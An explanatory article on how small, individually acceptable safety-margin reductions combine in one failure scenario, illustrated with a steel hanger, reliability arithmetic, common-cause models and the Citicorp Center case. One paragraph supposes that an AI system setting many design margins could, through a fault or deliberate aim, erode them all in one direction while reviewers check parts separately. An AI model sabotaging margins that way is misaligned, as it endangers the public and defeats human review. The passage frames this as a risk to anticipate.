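# Small Safety-Margin Reductions That Combine in a Single Failure Scenario

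## Safety margins and how designs are reviewed

A safety margin is the difference between what a part or system can withstand and what its designers expect it to face. Any large design contains many margins, from the extra thickness of a steel plate to the spare output of a power station. Reviewers usually check them one at a time. This is adequate for most purposes, but not for correlated erosion, in which several small margin reductions, each acceptable on its own, all take effect in the same failure scenario, such as a storm or a broken sensor. The design can then fail even though it passed every check.

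### A steel hanger

A part's factor of safety is its capacity divided by the demand on it. Demand is the load or stress on the part, and capacity is the most it can bear before it fails. For example, one corner of a walkway might hang from a roof beam by a vertical steel rod, called a hanger. If the walkway and the people on it pull on the rod with a force of 50 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of five tonnes, and the rod can bear 100 kilonewtons, its factor of safety is 2. Engineers who assess existing buildings often use the inverse, the demand-capacity ratio, which is 0.5 here. The closer that ratio comes to 1, the closer the part is to failing.

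Even a plain rod can fail in several ways, called failure modes. It can stretch permanently, snap where a hole or thread has thinned it, or tear out of the beam at its end. Each mode has its own capacity and needs its own factor. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) publishes the specification that governs much steel design in the United States. The 2016 edition set a factor of 1.67 for a tension member that stretches along its full section and 2.00 for one that breaks at its weakened section, so the hanger's factor of 2 is ordinary. The designer calculates both strengths and uses the lower one.

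A failure scenario, which structural engineers call a load case, is an event or set of conditions that tests the design. The scenario determines which margins matter together. Thin fireproofing on the rod and a slightly undersized bolt at its end both reduce safety margins, but a packed walkway with no fire tests only the bolt.

### Why margins exist

Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, and engineers have used explicit safety factors since the 1860s, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson recounts in *Safety Factors*. Hansson lists five things a factor compensates for: loads higher than foreseen, material worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error in design or calculation. For the hanger, these could include a crowd jumping in time to music, a weak batch of steel, a formula that ignores bending in the rod, or an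 arithmetic mistake. A factor can also compensate for poor workmanship, such as a badly cut thread.

Engineers disagree about how much of this a safety factor should cover. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, a NASA presentation, take a much narrower view than Hansson. They say the aircraft factor of 1.5 covers loads above the design limit, the resulting deflections, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They exclude modelling errors, variation in material properties, use of the wrong material and badly drilled holes. They leave those to competent analysis, separate statistical rules for materials, and quality assurance.

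When a design is reviewed, one engineer may accept a rough model because "the factor covers it", while another accepts a thin part for the same reason. Both are relying on the same safety factor, and they may not know about each other's decisions.

It would help if a safety factor were divided into separate shares for load and material, but often it isn't. The US Air Corps adopted a factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a general design requirement in 1934. Modlin and Zipay report that nobody could justify the number statistically at the time, but engineers had noticed that aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely. In toxicology, regulators commonly take the highest tested dose that causes no harm in animals and divide it by 100. Hansson explains that they now often account for the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans, multiplied by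 another 10 for differences among humans. A toxicologist can therefore at least ask which factor of 10 a new finding uses up, while an engineer with a single factor of 1.5 or 2 has no such breakdown.

### How reviews divide the work

No single person can check a whole building or aircraft, so organisations split the job, most basically by component. Under AISC's rules for allowable strength design, a structure meets the specification when each component's allowable strength at least equals its required strength. European-style design, which uses separate "partial" factors for loads and materials, works in much the same way. Teichgraeber (2023), in *Redundancy effects in partial safety factor design*, describes it as a method that engineers apply to one element and one failure mechanism at a time. Teichgraeber proposes an extra factor for the whole system's redundancy, which the element checks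 leave out.

Different disciplines also divide the work. A structural engineer sizes the hanger, an architect chooses the floor finish it carries, and a fire consultant specifies the coating. Much of the evidence is in separate documents. AISC accepts the manufacturer's certification as sufficient evidence that the steel in threaded rods conforms to its standard, so the structural engineer has no reason to test it.

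Designers also check some code clauses separately from others. For example, AISC's structural integrity requirements are meant to keep a damaged building connected, and designers evaluate them independently of the other strength requirements. According to the commentary, designers should not combine the forces from this check with any others.

Design codes do account for combinations of loads. AISC requires that a structure stay within every limit under all applicable load combinations, and its load factors allow for the chance that more than one extreme load occurs at once. Its stability rules also add a small sideways load to represent columns that stand slightly out of plumb. But designers seldom consider all the departures from a design together, such as slightly weak steel, a slightly thin rod and a slightly heavy floor. A one-at-a-time review judges each margin or change separately,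 with all the others at their nominal values.

Once a building is in use, reviewers assess one proposed change at a time, against explicit thresholds. *A Road Map to Structural Alterations in the International Existing Building Code*, by Ferriss and Auren, describes the thresholds in the 2009 and 2012 editions of that model code, which 41 US states have adopted in whole or in part. For a mid-level alteration, the code requires no analysis of an element that carries only gravity loads, such as a floor joist, if its stress increases by less than 5 percent. For an element that resists wind or earthquakes, the limit is a 10 percent increase in the demand-capacity ratio.

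A limit of 5 or 10 percent doesn't stop small losses from adding up if each alteration is measured from the building as the last one left it. The City of Chicago's *14R-8-806 Structural*, a section of its building rules, sets a cumulative limit for elements that resist wind and earthquakes. The comparison must include the effects of all additions and alterations since original construction, so the limit applies to their total rather than to each change. The City of Santa Ana in California has the same wording.

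### Five reductions of 7 percent

In the hanger example, five people might each look at one departure from the design. A materials engineer accepts steel that is slightly weaker than the calculation assumed. A shop inspector accepts a rod that is slightly thin, and a connection designer approves a revised end detail. The architect's floor finish turns out heavier than planned. An analyst has assumed that the walkway's weight spreads evenly among its hangers, but this hanger carries more than an equal share. Each departure reduces the ratio of capacity to demand by 7 percent.

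Suppose also that every reviewer allows a reduction of up to 10 percent. In practice, that limit applies to elements that resist wind and earthquakes. A hanger carries gravity load, and the 5 percent threshold that Ferriss and Auren describe would catch a 7 percent loss. Each reviewer assumes that everything else is as designed and finds that the factor of safety has fallen from 2.00 to 1.86, which is still above the minimum of 1.80. All five departures are therefore individually acceptable, meaning that each is within the limit when considered alone.

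But the other conditions also differ from the design. Five reductions of 7% each lower the safety factor from 2.00 to 1.39. The hanger still holds its expected load, so nothing looks wrong on an ordinary day. If a crowd makes the pull 50% larger than the designers expected, the rod breaks, although it would have survived comfortably with any one of the five departures alone. The probability of failure also rises by a far larger proportion than the factor falls.

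A hanger with a safety factor of exactly 2.00 has no spare margin in the design calculation, because it would fail AISC's check for breaking at 1.99. But the five departures enter through assumptions behind the calculation or decisions made after it, and the reviewers treat them as the ordinary deviations that a safety factor exists to absorb. AISC defines the factor as accounting for deviations of actual strength and load from their nominal values, and for uncertainty in the analysis. Each reviewer is therefore entitled to rely on the factor, but the problem is that five reviewers rely on the same one.

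The result also depends on all five losses falling on one rod under one crowd. If they were spread over five rods that never share a load, each rod would keep a safety factor of 1.86. A cumulative limit would also have stopped the sequence early. Under Chicago's wording, a 7 percent loss of capacity in a wind brace passes because it raises the brace's demand-capacity ratio by 7.5 percent, but a second such loss fails because it brings the total increase to nearly 16 percent.

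### Similar patterns

Correlated erosion is easy to confuse with a single large error. On August 1, 2007, the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed into the Mississippi, killing 13 people and injuring more than 100. Investigators found 16 fractured gusset plates, the flat plates that join the members of a truss. The plates were about half an inch thick where the design needed an inch, the Los Angeles Times reported in *I-35W bridge part designed too thin*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified the designer's error in those plates as the probable cause. A plate half the required thickness falls outside any reviewer's tolerance, so one competent recalculation would have exposed the error.

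Nobody made that recalculation in forty years. Inspectors look for wear and tear, and *NTSB investigators surprised by what they found* (MPR News, 2008) quotes the board's chairman, Mark Rosenker, explaining that inspections would not have identified a design error. The NTSB also listed as a safety issue that guidance for calculating how much load a bridge can safely carry left out gusset plates. Added weight contributed to the collapse too. MPR News describes how the state looked at the design again in 1977 and 1998, when it added lanes and thickened the roadway concrete from 6.5 inches to 8.5. But the plates were already about half as thick as they should have been before the state added that weight.

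The best-known failure of real hangers is the 1981 collapse of the walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) traced it to the joints between the hanger rods and the box beams. The original joint was inadequate, and a change during construction essentially doubled the load on it. The rods were also too weak, and a proper check would have rejected both them and the joint. STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* gives an allowable load of 20.9 kips (thousands of pounds) for the rods as built, against the 40.7 kips that the building code required.

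Some engineers think gross errors deserve most of the attention. Thorburn and MacArthur argued in 1993 that adjustments to partial safety factors mainly affect economy and serviceability, and that gross error in design or construction is the greatest risk to the public. This is their opinion, and they may well be right that gross errors kill more people. But reviewers who look only for gross errors would find none in the hanger with five small losses of margin.

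Creeping change is a more closely related concept. Goff, Wilday and Holroyd (2015), in *Creeping Changes*, define it as small changes, often unnoticed, that add up to a significant one. Because each step is so gradual, nobody assesses the risk. One of their cases is the RAF Nimrod that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Fuel leaks in the fleet had risen fourfold since 1983, to around 40 a year, and nobody had plotted the trend. On offshore platforms, they found that people had grown used to a scaffolding pole in front of a fire-protection nozzle and a refuge so corroded that its supports could no longer hold it up.

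Creeping change is by definition gradual, but the small changes need not affect the same scenario. A platform can have corroded handrails, outdated drawings and a shortage of spare parts, and no single event may ever test all of them. Correlated erosion requires the reductions to combine in one scenario, but it need not be gradual, since five reductions can enter a design in one afternoon.

Gyenes (2020), in *Learning from creeping changes*, describes a refinery fire in 2000 that began at a pipe connection. Workers had fitted the connection incorrectly in the 1950s, later modifications left the pipework around it without enough support, and operators tried to start the unit 19 times in the 11 weeks before the fire. Poor fit, poor support and repeated stress probably combined to crack the pipe by fatigue. Goff and colleagues warn that changes can interact even when each has gone through a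 proper approval process, and that the cumulative effect is hard to judge when several safety barriers are down under separate risk assessments.

Common-cause failure is the failure of several parts or barriers through one shared cause. Suppose the walkway has two hangers at each corner, either strong enough alone. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, multiplying the two gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. This calculation relies on the independence assumption, which is that one failure does not make another more likely. But if both hangers are attached to the same beam and the beam gives way, they fall together, even if both were sound. Correlated erosion differs because the design has already been weakened by several losses, possibly unrelated, that all reduce safety in the same scenario. A single supplier of weak steel could cause both correlated erosion and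 common-cause failure.

Delegating design to AI makes this pattern more pressing. In a conventional project, the people who choose the steel, size the bolts and estimate the crowd work partly apart, so their mistakes may occur in different places or cancel out. A single AI system may set all of those margins. A fault in that system, or a deliberate aim, could then push many of them in the same direction, which would break the assumption that errors are independent. Reviewers would still each check one part of the design against one pass mark, as they do now.

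## How small reductions combine: the arithmetic

A safety factor alone does not determine the probability of failure. A rod with a factor of 2 is very safe if its strength and load hardly vary, but much less safe if weak rods or unusually heavy crowds are common. An analyst comparing one 7% loss with five has to know how widely load and capacity vary, as well as how far apart they are.

### The load-strength model

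The load-strength model treats load and capacity as two uncertain quantities. For the hanger, the load is the heaviest pull any crowd will exert during the walkway's life, and the capacity is the strength of the rod the builders happen to install. The rod fails if the load exceeds the capacity. On a graph, each quantity forms a hump, with the load on the left and the capacity on the right, and failures come from where the two tails overlap. Civil engineers developed the model, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) applies it to reactors, where the "load" may be the temperature of the fuel during an accident.

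The reliability index summarizes the two humps in one number. It is the average margin divided by the margin's standard deviation, which measures how much the margin typically varies. Suppose the rod's capacity averages 100 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 12, and the load averages 50 with a standard deviation of 8. The average margin is then 50. If capacity and load vary independently, the margin's standard deviation is the square root of 12² + 8², or 14.4, and the index is 50 / 14.4 = 3.47. For bell-shaped (normal) distributions, each index corresponds to one failure probability: 2.3% for an index of 2, 0.13% for 3 and 0.003% for 4.

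American load factors for buildings come from this index. In 1980 NIST calculated it for beams, columns, walls and welds that met the design rules of the day, using the heaviest loads expected in 50 years. The typical index was 3.0 for gravity loads, 2.5 for combinations that included wind and 1.75 for those that included earthquakes. The researchers then chose load factors that roughly reproduced those values.

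Taken literally, the three indices correspond to failure probabilities of 0.13%, 0.6% and 4% over 50 years. But NIST's researchers called such probabilities "notional", meaning that engineers can use them to compare designs but not to predict how many will fail. One of their examples is a steel beam under a fixed bending load, where the strength of the steel and the shape of the section vary somewhat. A simple formula gives an index of 3.97 if the analyst writes the failure condition in terms of the beam's total strength, but 4.28 if the analyst writes it in terms of stress. A more careful method, which works from the most likely point of failure and allows for the shape of the distributions, gives 5.14. The corresponding failure probabilities for the same beam range from about 1 in 28,000 to about 1 in 7 million. Comparisons between the hanger's probabilities are likewise more trustworthy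 than the values.

### One reduction and five

Losses of margin are usually given as percentages, so they combine by multiplication. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the lognormal version of the model, in which the logarithm of the capacity-to-load ratio follows a bell curve, is easier to use. The index is then the logarithm of the median ratio, divided by the standard deviation of the ratio's logarithm.

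In this example, the hanger's median capacity is twice its median load, where the median is the value that half of all outcomes exceed. The ratio of capacity to load has a log standard deviation of 0.20. This could come from 0.16 for the load and 0.12 for the capacity, since 0.16² + 0.12² = 0.20². The true ratio then lies between 1.6 and 2.4 about two times in three. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the index is 0.693 / 0.20 = 3.47, and the failure probability is 0.026%, or about 1 in 3,800.

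One 7% reduction lowers the ratio to 2.00 × 0.93 = 1.86. The logarithm of 1.86 is 0.621, the index is 0.621 / 0.20 = 3.10, and the failure probability is 0.096%, or about 1 in 1,000. Repeating the calculation for up to five reductions on the same failure mode gives the following results.

| Reductions of 7% | Ratio of capacity to load | Reliability index | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.47 | 0.026% |
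| 1 | 1.86 | 3.10 | 0.096% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 2.74 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 1.61 | 2.38 | 0.87% |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.01 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 4.9% |

Each reduction lowers the index by the same 0.36, because the logarithm of 0.93 is −0.073 and 0.073 / 0.20 = 0.36. The first reduction multiplies the probability of failure by 3.6 and the fifth by 2.2, and all five together multiply it by nearly 190. The choice of distribution matters little at this end of the table. With the bell curves of the earlier example and all five reductions applied to the capacity, the final probability is 4.5%.

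A reviewer who sees only one of the five departures correctly calculates that it adds 0.07 percentage points to the failure probability. Five such additions would bring the total to 0.37%, but the true figure is 13 times as high, so adding up the five reviewers' findings would not reveal the problem. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency began its work on margins partly because of this concern. It warned that the combined effect of several design changes to a plant can exceed the sum of their separate effects, while the plant still meets every regulatory requirement.

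Comparing the index with a target has the same weakness. One loss lowers the hanger's index to 3.10, still above the 3.0 that NIST found typical for gravity loads. A second loss lowers it to 2.74, and after five it is below even the 1.75 for earthquakes.

The risk rises much less if the five losses affect five separate failure modes. The rod might stretch, snap at its thread, strip its nut, tear out of the roof beam or pull through the walkway's frame. If each mode starts with a ratio of 2.00 and loses 7%, each has a failure probability of 0.096%, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.00096)⁵, or about 0.5%. With all five modes intact, that chance would be 0.13%, so the spread-out losses multiply the risk by 3.6, compared with 38 when all five losses fall on one mode and the other four are intact. The 0.5% is an overestimate because it treats the modes as independent, but one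 crowd pulls on all five, so some of their failures would coincide.

The 4.9% for concentrated losses is an average over all the crowds the walkway might carry. Failure is far more likely when the crowd pulls 50% harder than the median one. Only the rod's strength then remains uncertain, and an intact hanger breaks in 0.8% of cases, a hanger with one loss in 3.7%, and a hanger with all five in 73%.

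### Margins that shrink unnoticed

An analyst who tracks only the probability of failure can miss early losses of margin. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's method counts margin as lost only if the probability of exceeding a safety limit changes. One such limit for reactor fuel is a peak temperature of 1,204 °C in the metal cladding. If a plant raises its power and the peak temperature in some accident rises from 800 °C to 850 °C, the method shows no loss of margin. The agency acknowledges that some experts would still call this an erosion of margin.

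Later changes start from a higher temperature, so the same increase adds more risk. If the predicted peak temperature has a standard deviation of 50 °C, and four increases of 50 °C bring it to 1,000 °C, the chance of exceeding the limit is still only about 1 in 44,000. A fifth increase would make it about 1 in 1,000, and a sixth nearly 2%. A reviewer might blame the sixth change for the whole problem, although it was no larger than the first.

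Percentages can also mislead when two large forces nearly cancel. NIST gives the example of a structure with 400 pounds per square inch of compression from its own weight and 500 of tension from the wind at the same point. The net tension is 100 and the strength is 200, so the factor of safety appears to be 2. But a wind load only 20% higher raises the net tension to 600 − 400 = 200, which equals the entire strength. According to NIST, others have attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England to this effect.

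Small departures from the design reduce the factor of safety disproportionately here. If the wind load is 7% higher, the net tension is 135 and the factor falls to 1.48. If the structure is 7% lighter, the net tension is 128 and the factor falls to 1.56. With both changes, the net tension is 535 − 372 = 163 and the factor falls to 1.23. A 10% limit on each input would have allowed both changes without indicating that the factor of safety had fallen by nearly 40%.

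### Random deviations and deviations in one direction

Engineers often expect small deviations to cancel in part, and random ones do. *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, gives the usual rule for combining independent uncertainties, the root sum of squares. The analyst squares each uncertainty, adds the squares and takes the square root. Five independent deviations of 7% therefore combine to √(5 × 7²) ≈ 15.7%, rather than their simple sum of 35%.

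The squares come from squaring the total deviation. For two deviations a and b, this gives a² + b² + 2ab. If a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, ab is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages zero and only the squares remain. The chance that five such deviations all reduce the margin is 1 in 32.

Deviations in the same direction do not cancel. Five successive losses of 7% leave 0.93⁵ = 0.696 of the original ratio, a reduction of about 30%. This is slightly less than 5 × 7% = 35% because each loss is 7% of what remained before it.

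The 16% from random deviations and the 30% from losses in the same direction also affect the reliability index differently. Random deviations widen the spread of possible strengths without lowering the average, so they increase the index's denominator. If the hanger's original spread of 0.20 did not already include them, five random deviations with a standard deviation of 7% each would raise it to √(0.20² + 5 × 0.07²) = 0.254. The index would then be 0.693 / 0.254 = 2.73, and the failure probability 0.32%. Five 7% losses in the same direction lower the average ratio and give a failure probability of 4.9%, about 15 times as high.

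In many real cases, the deviations are partly correlated. JCGM's general formula adds a term for each pair of deviations, proportional to their correlation, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move exactly in step. With a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, five deviations of 7% combine to 21%, compared with 16% if they were unrelated. A correlation of 0.5 gives 27%, and a correlation of 1 gives 35%.

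JCGM illustrates the extreme case with ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected end to end. A laboratory has calibrated all ten against the same reference resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. The root sum of squares would give an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the whole chain. The correct answer is 1 ohm, because an error in the reference shifts all ten values together. Each resistor's certificate is accurate, so nobody could find the problem by reading a single certificate.

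Designs have many shared sources of error like the reference resistor, such as a handbook value used in several calculations. The approval process can also favour changes that reduce margin. Few people need permission to make a rod thicker than the drawing shows, so most requests that reach a reviewer are for something thinner, cheaper or later. A root sum of squares would therefore be the wrong way to combine the reductions from approved requests, even if people submitted them independently.

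The JCGM guide also describes measuring how much each input matters by changing that input alone and holding the others constant, as in a one-at-a-time review. The guide notes that this gives only a straight-line approximation of how the inputs produce the result. When the true relationship curves significantly, the guide requires extra terms in the calculation. The hanger's failure probability curves very sharply, which is why the separate findings added up to 0.37% instead of 4.9%.

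### Three barriers and a storm

Designers often protect against failure with backups, so that an accident requires several things to go wrong. Multiplying the probabilities of those failures gives the probability of an accident only if the failures are independent. Zio (2025) gives an example in a lecture on dependent failures. Suppose a component fails with probability 0.2, and the designer wants a system that fails less than once in 10 billion. Fifteen components in parallel appear to be enough, since 0.2¹⁵ is about 0.3 in 10 billion. But if all fifteen use one power supply, which fails with probability 1 in 100,000, the system's failure probability is at least that high, or about 300,000 times the calculated figure.

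An inspector can find a shared power supply on a drawing, but barriers that share no equipment can still depend on each other if the same conditions weaken them all. For example, a basement might have three barriers against flooding: a wall, a set of pumps and a sealed door. A severe storm comes in 1% of years. Each barrier fails with probability 0.1 in a storm year and 0.005 in any other year. Given the weather, the barriers fail independently, and the basement floods only if all three fail in the same year.

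Each barrier's average failure rate is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00595 a year.

Now suppose that small losses of margin raise each barrier's failure probability in a storm from 0.1 to 0.2, and change nothing in ordinary years. The average becomes

0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00695 a year,

an increase of 17%. A record covering 1,000 years of service by such barriers would contain about seven failures instead of six, which nobody could tell apart from chance.

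The correct calculation for all three barriers treats storm years and ordinary years separately. Before the change, the probability of flooding is

0.01 × 0.1³ + 0.99 × 0.005³ = 0.0000101 a year,

or about once in 99,000 years. Afterwards it is

0.01 × 0.2³ + 0.99 × 0.005³ = 0.0000801 a year,

or about once in 12,500 years. The risk has risen almost eightfold, because each barrier has become twice as likely to fail in a storm and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

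An analyst who multiplies the averages gets a very different answer:

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate of one barrier | 0.595% a year | 0.695% a year | 1.17 times |
| All three fail, multiplying the averages | once in 4.7 million years | once in 3.0 million years | 1.6 times |
| All three fail, correct calculation | once in 99,000 years | once in 12,500 years | 7.9 times |

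Multiplying the averages understates the risk by a factor of 48 before the change and 239 after it. The error grows as the barriers get worse, which is when the owner most needs an accurate figure.

The reason is that single and triple failures mostly happen in different weather. Before the change, storm years account for only 17% of single-barrier failures but 99% of the years in which all three barriers fail. Records of individual barriers mostly describe ordinary years, while the flood risk depends almost entirely on storm years. Texas grid planners faced a similar difficulty in February 2021, when cold weather disabled many power plants at once.

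The example assumes that the analyst knows how likely each barrier is to fail in a storm. In practice this is the hardest number to find, since a barrier may have been through only one or two severe storms, or none. But the owner can still roughly estimate each barrier's chance of failing in the same storm, which is more useful here than a precise average over all conditions.

### The beta-factor model

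When analysts cannot list every shared cause, they can add a general allowance for common-cause failure. The best-known simple version is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed in the mid-1970s. It splits each component's failure probability, p, into a fraction β from shared causes that disable every component in the group and a remaining fraction 1 − β from independent causes.

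In the previous section's pair of hangers, each rod had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and multiplying the two chances gave 1 in a million for losing both. Suppose that β, the fraction of each rod's failures that come from a shared cause, is 0.1. The chance that both rods fail independently is then (0.9 × 0.001)², or about 0.8 in a million, and the chance that a shared cause breaks both is 0.1 × 0.001, or 100 in a million. The total is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third rod would hardly help, because in this model a shared cause breaks all three.

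That assumption makes the model easy to use, since the analyst needs only one extra number, but it also means that β cannot represent a shared cause that disables two components out of three. In the storm example, an analyst has to set β at about 0.0017 to reproduce the true probability that all three barriers fail. The model then gives a chance of about 4.5 in 100,000 a year that the wall and the pumps both fail. The true figure is 12.5 in 100,000, almost three times as high. A larger β would correct the figure for two barriers but make the figure for three too high.

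Keeping β fixed also hides correlated erosion. If an analyst kept β at 0.0017 and updated only the barriers' average failure rate, from 0.595% to 0.695%, the calculated chance of a flood would rise by 18%, but the actual chance has risen almost eightfold. β would have to increase about sevenfold, to 0.0115, to match the new risk. Analysts usually estimate β from past failures, but small losses of margin can change how strongly the components depend on each other before any failure occurs.

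Later models use more parameters. The alpha-factor model has a separate fraction for failure events that involve one component, two components, and so on, so it can distinguish the loss of two barriers from the loss of three. According to O'Connor and Mosleh in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment of Common Cause*, it is one of the most widely adopted models, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supports it with a failure database and software. O'Connor and Mosleh extend the model to account for the causes of failures, and *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines another attempt to do so. The cause matters for correlated erosion because a worn pump and a badly designed pump may fail equally often on average but respond differently to a storm.

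Assuming more dependence between failures can sometimes make a system less safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has warned that uncertainties in common-cause modelling can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for such failures, which could affect decisions based on risk. An owner who believes that one shared cause will defeat every backup may stop paying for backups that would have worked. In the basement example, the third barrier reduces the flood risk by a factor of 12 even with the storm included, although multiplying the averages would give a factor of 168.

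### From single members to whole structures

NIST calculated its reliability indices for single members and connections. A building's index can differ from 3.0 even if every beam and column in it has an index of 3.0. Suppose a structure has 100 members, each with a failure probability of 0.13%, and would collapse if any one failed. The structure's failure probability would be 0.13% if the same conditions would break all the members together, and about 13% if the members fail independently. It could also be anywhere in between.

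A shared cause makes an accident more likely when all the barriers must fail, but less likely when any single failure is enough, because many of the failures then happen in the same event instead of in separate ones. An analyst therefore cannot choose a "cautious" level of dependence without working out how the members support each other.

Clearly, fewer than 13% of buildings collapse. Members share loads, neighbouring members can often take over from a broken one, and conventional design calculations may be more cautious than they appear. NIST acknowledged that its methods simplified how real buildings behave. But some of this extra safety depends on the neighbouring members having spare margin.

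A walkway hung from four rods shows how this reserve disappears. Suppose each rod carries 50 kilonewtons and can bear 100. If one breaks and the other three share its load equally, each carries 67 kilonewtons and still has a safety factor of 1.50. If all the rods have suffered the five reductions, each can bear only 70, and the factor after the first break is 1.04. The walkway has the same nominal redundancy as before, but the jolt of the first rod breaking would probably break the others.

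The load factors in design codes also rely on statistics about ordinary construction. NIST's researchers derived them from the average strengths of materials and members and from how much those strengths vary. Five losses in the same direction change the average, so the same factors no longer give the same reliability index. A designer would not see the change, because the code supplies the factors and does not require designers to calculate the index.

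NIST adopted Turkstra's rule for combining loads such as wind and snow. Under this rule, the designer takes one load at its highest lifetime value and the others at their values at an arbitrary moment. The researchers considered this a good approximation in many practical cases, partly because failures often occur when one load becomes extreme, but noted that it can be unsafe when two loads are near their maximums at the same time.

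Turkstra's rule does not cover departures from the design, but a reviewer can recalculate the structure with the known departures included. The hanger's five departures can be present or absent in only 32 combinations, and the worst one is obvious. A project with 30 departures has more than a billion combinations, and some may matter only under a particular load, so reviewers of large designs need computer searches or random sampling to find the dangerous ones.

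## Citicorp Center: bolted joints and diagonal wind

Citicorp Center, now called 601 Lexington Avenue, is a 59-story office tower in midtown Manhattan. In July 1978, nine months after it opened, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, concluded that a storm New York could expect about once in 16 years might blow it down. Welders strengthened the tower at night that summer, and the public did not learn the real reason until 1995. Engineering teachers have since used the case as a standard example of reasonable decisions that were dangerous together. But in 2019 researchers at NIST recalculated the wind loads for a very similar tower and found that the diagonal wind LeMessurier feared was less severe than wind blowing straight at a face.

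### A tower on four legs

A church on one corner of the site sold its land on condition that Citicorp build a new church there with no tower columns passing through it. LeMessurier therefore put the tower's four outer legs, each 114 feet high, under the middles of its faces instead of at the corners, which overhang by 72 feet.

Forty-eight steel braces behind the façade make this possible. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the New Yorker article that made the story public, describes six tiers of eight braces. In each tier, two braces form a large V on every face and carry load from the corners to a middle column that continues down into the leg. Each brace is eight stories tall and made of several pieces. LeMessurier's drawings specified five welded joints per brace.

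The steel frame weighed 25,000 tons, compared with 60,000 for the Empire State Building, so the tower would sway noticeably in wind. LeMessurier added a tuned mass damper to keep the tenants comfortable. The damper was a 400-ton concrete block near the roof that slid on a film of oil to counteract the building's motion, and it needed electricity to work.

### Bolts instead of welds

The steel contractor, Bethlehem Steel, offered Citicorp a $250,000 credit to bolt the joints rather than weld them, and LeMessurier's New York office accepted in August 1974. The engineers supplied the load at each joint, Bethlehem designed bolts for those loads, and the engineers approved the drawings. Kremer's 2002 critical study, *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case*, calls the bolts weaker than welds but entirely adequate for the loads Bethlehem was given.

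The change from welds to bolts made each joint's strength depend on the designer's load calculation. A full-penetration weld fuses the steel through its whole thickness, so the joint is about as strong as the pieces it connects, whatever the load. With bolts, the designer chooses the number to suit the calculated load, and if that figure is too low, the joint is too weak.

The load calculations considered only wind blowing square to a face. The city's building code required no other direction, and for a building with columns at its corners, square wind is normally the worst case. Kremer argues that meeting the code did not justify leaving out diagonal wind for such an unusual structure. Until 1968 the code had required buildings to resist wind "from any direction", and many designers of tall buildings still considered diagonal wind.

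LeMessurier said that he first examined diagonal wind in 1978 and learned of the bolts only that May. But Robert McNamara, who managed the project in LeMessurier's Cambridge office, told Kremer that LeMessurier had studied diagonal wind early on and decided that it did not govern the design. McNamara said that he and LeMessurier later discussed the bolts, including how far they would stretch and how that would affect the tower's movement. If McNamara is right, the firm dismissed diagonal wind while the design still called for welded joints, and did not reconsider it when it approved the bolts.

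### The 1978 calculation

Two students asked about the tower in 1978. Lee DeCarolis, an architecture student, telephoned LeMessurier to ask why the columns were not at the corners. In *Citicorp Building*, DeCarolis recalls knowing nothing about diagonal wind at the time. Diane Hartley, an engineering student at Princeton, calculated that diagonal wind would stress the tower significantly more than wind hitting a face squarely. Whitbeck and Plosky (2006) report in *William LeMessurier* that a junior engineer in the New York office assured Hartley that the design was "more efficient". He promised to send her his diagonal-wind calculations, but she never received them. She noticed that the calculations he did send lacked a second engineer's initials.

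LeMessurier then calculated the effect of diagonal wind himself and found that it raised the force in four of the eight braces in each tier by 40%. Wind on one face loads all eight braces, and a diagonal wind pushes on two faces at once. In half the braces the two effects cancel, and in the other half they add. A force at 45 degrees to both faces has a component of 71% in each direction, and the two add up to about 140%, which is probably where the 40% increase comes from. In a 1995 lecture LeMessurier said the force in those four braces doubled, which would be true if each face received the full wind load instead of 71% of it.

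The braces could carry the extra force, but the bolts were more sensitive to it. The bolts carry only the difference between the wind's pull and the compression from gravity, as in NIST's example of a structure whose weight offsets most of the wind tension. Suppose the wind pulls with 1,000 kips and gravity presses with 750, so the bolts carry 250. If the wind's pull rises by 40% to 1,400 kips, the compression stays at 750 and the bolts carry 650. Their load has risen by 160%, the same increase LeMessurier found.

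He also found that his office had allowed too little for this effect. Vardaro (2016) explains in *LeMessurier Stands Tall* that the AISC rules of the time let an engineer subtract only three-quarters of the gravity load from the wind tension in a column. LeMessurier's office had classified the braces as truss members, which were exempt from that rule, and subtracted the full gravity load. Penn State's *Citicorp Center*, a teaching page that draws on the 1995 lecture, illustrates the difference with a wind tension of 2,000 kips, a gravity load of 1,600 kips and bolts that can each carry 100 kips. The table extends that example to a diagonal wind that raises the wind tension by 40%.

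| | Subtracting all the gravity load | Subtracting three-quarters of it |
|---|---|---|
| Square wind, 2,000 kips | 400 kips, 4 bolts | 800 kips, 8 bolts |
| Diagonal wind, 2,800 kips | 1,200 kips, 12 bolts | 1,600 kips, 16 bolts |

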